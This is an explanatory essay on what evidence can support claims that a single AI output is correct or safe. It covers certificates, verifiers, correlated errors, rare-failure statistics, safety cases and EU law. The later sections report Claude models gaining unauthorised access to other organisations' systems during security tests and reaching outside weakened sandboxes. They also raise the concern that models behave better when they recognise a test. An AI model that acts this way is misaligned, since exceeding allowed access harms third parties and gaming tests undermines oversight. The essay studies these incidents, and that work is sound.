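For image classifiers, researchers have developed certificates that apply to one input but guarantee something weaker than correctness. The best-known method is *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019. It works as follows:

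1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy, and return the most common answer.
3. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The returned answer stays the same for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

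of the original.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is about 1.16. The exact values of p_A and p_B are unknown, so the method estimates them conservatively from the noisy copies. The certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, which was 99.9% in the original experiments.

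On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier built by Cohen and colleagues was correct and certifiably stable to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues applied a related idea to language models by deleting parts of a prompt and running a safety filter on what remains. If the filter catches a harmful prompt when nothing has been added to it, an attacker can't hide that prompt by adding text to the end, up to a fixed length.

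These certificates show that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that calls every X-ray healthy gives the same answer for every noisy copy, so its answers are as stable as possible, including for patients with a collapsed lung. The 49% and 71% figures include only images that the classifier got right, which the researchers identified using labels. A user with a new image has no label, so they can't tell from the certificate whether the answer is correct.

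Stability would be more informative if the user knew the right answers to some very similar cases. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, judged each prediction by its support in the training data, for example by the labels of the nearest training examples. They compared examples by their raw inputs and by the network's internal representations. Their method can also identify regions where the data provide too little support to judge a prediction. This is evidence about one output, but it comes from a group of similar cases, so the user still has to choose a reference class by deciding how to measure similarity.

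### Checks that make mistakes

When no exact check exists, a developer can train a second model to accept or reject the first model's answers. Suppose such a *learned verifier* accepts 98% of the medical model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The verifier accepts 9,310 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right with probability

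9,310 / 9,410 ≈ 98.9%.

It rejects 190 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so a rejected answer is right only 32% of the time.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds of a right answer start at 19 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, which gives about 93 to 1. This multiplier, rather than the verifier's overall accuracy, measures how useful the check is, as with the two hypothetical Covid detectors.

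The verifier's 98% and 20% rates are also averages, measured on a set of marked answers, so it may do better or worse on the case in hand. The result also depends on the model's accuracy before the check. The medical model is 59% accurate on questions about rare conditions, and the verifier's acceptance raises that to only 88%, even if the verifier is just as good on rare conditions.

Shared errors weaken the check further. The medical model and the verifier may have learned from the same sources, so a mistake that fools one is likely to fool the other. If the developer measured the 20% on mistakes made by unrelated models, the verifier could accept far more of this model's mistakes:

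| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answer right, any question | Accepted answer right, rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 74% |
| 80% | 95.9% | 64% |
| 98% | 95% | 59% |

In the last row the verifier shares nearly all the model's errors, and its approval adds nothing to the original average.

A second verifier helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. If it has the same acceptance rates and its errors are independent, acceptance by both raises the odds that the answer is correct to 19 × 4.9 × 4.9, or about 456 to 1, which is a probability of 99.8%. If it accepts exactly the same answers as the first, the probability stays at 98.9%.

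Real models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option test would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so choosing a verifier from another company isn't enough to make its errors independent.

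A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the verifier on the medical model's own mistakes. The test of 2,000 questions produced only 100 mistakes, 82 of them about rare conditions. If the verifier accepted 20 of the 100, its true rate of accepting mistakes could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, and the chance that an accepted answer is right would be between about 98.5% and 99.3%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

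A user without a verifier can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. This check is also fallible, and it becomes less useful the more often wrong answers match each other.

Suppose a model answers four-option questions and is right 95% of the time. The table shows the chance that an answer is right after the model has repeated it in separate sessions. In the first two rows, the model's wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options. In the last row, whenever the model gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer in every session.

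| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Two matching answers | Five matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every question | 95% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 99% on common questions, 59% on rare ones | 95% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 100% on most questions, 0% on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Comparing a model's repeated answers is a good way to detect errors it makes only some of the time, but it can't detect errors the model makes every time. With sampling switched off, any model gives almost the same answer on each run, so agreement between the answers is very weak evidence that they are correct.

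Both kinds of error have appeared in recent tests. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models' errors were fairly scattered within each family of variants, so asking the same question again or asking a close variant would expose many of them.

The medical tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal give less reason to rely on agreement between models. On some licensing-exam questions, none of the twelve models gave the answer in the key, so a doctor who consulted all of them would not have seen it. Some of those keyed answers may have been wrong.

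Matching answers are also much weaker evidence if the models can see each other's work, because models may adopt a group's wrong answer, as they did in Hu and Su's experiments. Five agents that agree after a discussion may provide little more evidence than the first agent's answer alone, so a user who wants to count votes should collect each agent's answer separately.

A developer can measure the value of agreement the same way as the value of a learned verifier. If five answers match on 90% of the questions that the medical model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3. This raises the probability from 95% to 98.3% for a question of unknown type, and from 59% to 81% for a question about a rare condition. If the model repeats most of its mistakes about rare conditions every time, agreement will raise the 59% by less.

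## Which safety claims about one output can be defended

Even a reliable check for correctness doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do. Wrong answers can be anything from harmless to fatal. An output can also be harmful without being wrong, as when an AI agent finishes its task with a password it had no permission to use. The most serious harms are usually rare, so they often don't occur in developers' tests.

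### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose doctors mark 3,000 randomly chosen answers from the invented medical model and find none that would endanger a patient. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For n tests,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

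Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Here 3/n is 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of answers are dangerous. At that rate, a million answers would still include 1,000 dangerous ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need to test three million answers and find no dangerous ones.

The 0.1% is an upper limit. A best guess would be lower, and Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next answer is dangerous at about one in 3,000. The limit assumes that the doctors notice every dangerous answer and that the answers are independent. If the doctors miss half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the answers come in groups of ten that are all safe or all dangerous, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

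For severe harms, a 0.1% chance that an answer is dangerous may be too high to justify acting on it. Acting is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer would do less than 999 times as much harm as a safe one does good, because the odds of a safe answer are 999 to 1.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and it is difficult to show that software meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the requirement is not extravagant, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

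Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no earlier opinion about its failure rate should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore only 50%. To have an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure, the program must already have run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Much the same formula holds for counts of answers. After 3,000 safe answers, the chance that the next million will all be safe is about 0.3%.

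Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most common ones appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Bayesians reply that engineers are seldom completely ignorant, since they know how a program was built and how its predecessors performed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, this knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. But if a developer needs an even chance of another million hours and can test for only 1,000, the prior knowledge has to count as the other 999,000.

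Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can usually justify such strong opinions. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same "ignorant" reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 (92%) chance of being good. They think a good record and a long failure-free test together are better than either alone, but not dramatically so.

Another Bayesian reply is that a program might have no faults. Suppose a developer starts out 50% confident that the medical model never gives a dangerous answer, and 50% confident that it gives one in every 10,000 answers. After 3,000 safe answers, they should be 57% confident that it never does, and so about 57% confident that the next million answers will be safe. That is far better than 0.3%, but nearly all of it comes from the initial 50%. Starting at 50% might be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness.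 It is hard to defend for a language model that samples its answers, because the model usually assigns even terrible answers some tiny probability.

Regulators sometimes have to decide without full verification. *Design for Validation* describes the certification of the Airbus A320, an airliner that depended on flight-critical digital systems. The British Civil Aviation Authority approved the aircraft, although Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitted that it was "not able to establish" some things about the software to a fully verifiable level.

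### Forecasting failures from ordinary tests

Evaluators can get more out of each test prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a harmful request once might comply if someone asked 100,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts:

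1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With invented numbers and a factor of 0.75, the forecast looks like this:

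| Riskiest prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.0006% | Test |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.012% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

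In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other texts that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The researchers checked its forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. A forecast about the riskiest prompt in 100,000 also doesn't identify which user will send it.

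Later methods estimate the risk of a single prompt, which is closer to what one user needs. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report that they can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. They draw the samples from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers often, and then weight each harmful answer y by

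(probability of y under the model being tested) / (probability of y under the unsafe model).

An answer that the unsafe model gives 20% of the time and the tested model gives 0.002% of the time gets a weight of 0.0001. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the tested model's risk. This estimate can be far too low if the tested model causes harm in a way that the unsafe model hardly ever does, because the samples will probably not include it.

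In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use its internal activity to repeatedly shift sampling towards half-written answers that seem likely to turn harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare stages. If an output passes each of six stages with probability 1 in 10, it passes all six with probability 1 in a million, and each stage's probability is easy to measure.

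Any estimate of how often a model will fail depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries. It used 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model, and compared three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. An incident forecast is hard to interpret without the definition of failure it is based on.

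### Copies that fail together

Every user of a model runs a copy of the same weights. If the copy in Lisbon gives dangerous advice about two drugs, the copies in Porto and Madrid will probably give it too. A failure rate of 0.1% means an average of 1,000 failures in a million uses whether or not the failures are related, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| How failures are related | Chance of no failures | If there are failures |
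|---|---|---|
| Each use fails independently | Practically 0 | About 940 to 1,060 |
| 1,000 questions, each asked 1,000 times; the model always or never fails on each | 37% | 1,000, 2,000 or more |
| One shared trigger affects every use | 99.9% | A million |

A hospital might cope with 1,000 scattered mistakes over a year, but not with 1,000 identical overdoses in a week. A test with no failures is also less reassuring when failures share a trigger, because the trigger may never appear during the test. But the developer can repair a shared fault in every copy at once.

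Adding a different model as a backup helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two medical models each get 1% of common questions and 41% of rare ones wrong, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. They are both wrong on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

of questions, almost seven times the 0.25% that complete independence would give. There is still clear evidence that separate versions bring some improvement over one, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*. But two products aren't always two models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have different safeguards but are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

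Rare failures can cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. All four tests came from the same evaluation partner, and each time the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was really online. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

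Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but nothing similar could have happened in most of those transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and found three of the incidents, or about one in 47,000. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic had missed in that search.

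### Reading a figure of 3.1%

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used material from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The testers had deliberately weakened this one. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Mythos 5 had used outside material in 39% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

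In 1,800 scenarios, 3.1% is about 56. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 4.0%, but it would be wider if many were variations on the same set-up. The result is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to overstep in such scenarios, and it rules out any claim that Mythos 5.2 never does.

The 3.1% is the rate of overstepping in runs that offer an opportunity to do so, as the test did, so the rate across ordinary runs may be different. Suppose that one ordinary run in 1,000 offers such an opportunity, and that the model takes it 3.1% of the time and never oversteps otherwise. Then 31 ordinary runs in a million would overstep. The one in 1,000 is invented, but a user needs an estimate of how often these opportunities arise to apply the test result to their own run. The real rate could also be higher if the model behaves better when it recognises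 a test.

The 3.1% is also an average over the scenarios, so a user should consider relevant details of their own run, such as the instructions. In a separate test called Siren, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), Anthropic gave models routine tasks and put something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundaries made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. For five of the six models, removing text that gave them broad authority or told them to search thoroughly lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points.

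The definition of overstepping matters just as much. In Siren, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in only 0.6% to 1.6% did they use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. All of these tests were designed to put models under pressure, and the Siren models ran without the safeguards in released products.

### Five kinds of claim

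A developer who wants to reassure the Lisbon doctor about the medical model's answer could make claims of five kinds. The test results in this table are invented, and none of the marked answers was dangerous:

| Claim | Premises | Who can assert it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate on a stated population: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of answers to questions like those doctors sent in March are dangerous." | 3,000 random answers from March; markers who recognise danger | Whoever drew and marked the sample | A biased sample, missed dangers, a new model version or a change in the questions |
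| A rate for a stated group: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of answers to drug-interaction questions in Portuguese are dangerous." | 300 random answers from that group; a group fixed in advance | Whoever tested the group | Choosing the group after seeing the results, or knowing that the case belongs to a riskier subgroup |
| A rate among outputs that passed a stated check: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.2% of answers that pass our database check are dangerous." | 1,500 random accepted answers; the same check in use | Whoever runs the check and marked accepted answers | Retrying until an answer passes, or changing the model or the check |
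| A certificate for this output: "This dose is within the hospital's limit for a patient of this weight." | A sound checking program, the right limit and the right weight | Anyone who can run the program | A bug, an outdated limit or a wrong weight |
| "This output is safe." | Knowledge of every serious way it could harm this patient, and grounds for ruling each one out | Someone who has examined the answer and the patient | One harm they overlooked |

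The 1% limit for Portuguese drug-interaction questions is ten times the overall limit only because the developer tested a tenth as many, so it isn't evidence that those questions are more dangerous. But if the doctor has reason to think the model does worse in Portuguese, the 1% limit is more relevant to her, because the overall sample may include very few questions like hers.

A certificate doesn't depend on how often the model fails, but it covers only the property that was checked. A dose certified to be within the hospital's limit could still harm a patient who takes another drug.

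A pharmacist who has looked up both drugs and knows the patient's kidney function can reasonably judge that an output is safe, although she may be wrong. A developer can't conclude this from a clean test, because even the strictest limit in the table allows some dangerous answers and the test doesn't show whether this output is one of them.

Anyone making a claim about an agent also needs to state whether a rate applies to each step or to a whole run. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the run has an 18% chance of causing harm at least once.

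### Claims in published safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much the same form. In its section on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend), the *Risk Report* defends eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. These claims concern models and how people use them, not single outputs. They are closest to claims about a rate on a stated population, but their headline wording uses "low" or "unlikely" instead of a number.

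The argument for the claim about undetected misalignment is similar to the Bayesian reply about aircraft software. It combines experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, a review of how the models were trained, and tests of the models themselves. The combined evidence is stronger if these sources have unrelated weaknesses. They could share a weakness if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, because this would affect both the new tests and the record of earlier models.

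These ratings involve a lot of judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. By November, the rating for Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk was "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating but described such assessments as "a function of vibes".

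Anthropic sometimes publishes a rate. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 reported that one kind of unwanted behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs), and that the model was trying to finish the user's task when it happened. A rate for a stated population is much easier to test than a description such as "low". But this rate still allows almost 100 cases in a million outputs, and it includes only the cases monitoring caught. Outsiders can't check it without access to Anthropic's records.

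### Declared accuracy and explanations in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires the first two kinds of claim. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how that accuracy was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, when appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Neither article requires a guarantee about a single output.

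Article 86 does concern single cases. People can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It doesn't apply to a system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so it might not help the Lisbon doctor's patient.

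Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 and the accuracy rules for Annex III systems applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the accuracy rules for those systems to as late as 2 December 2027. Where that delay applies, providers don't yet have to declare an accuracy figure. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but it would also delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone could use Article 86 before those rules apply.

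The EU's data protection law has given people a related right since 2018, mainly for decisions made entirely by machine. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer could learn how the company reached its assessment, but not necessarily how often such assessments are right.
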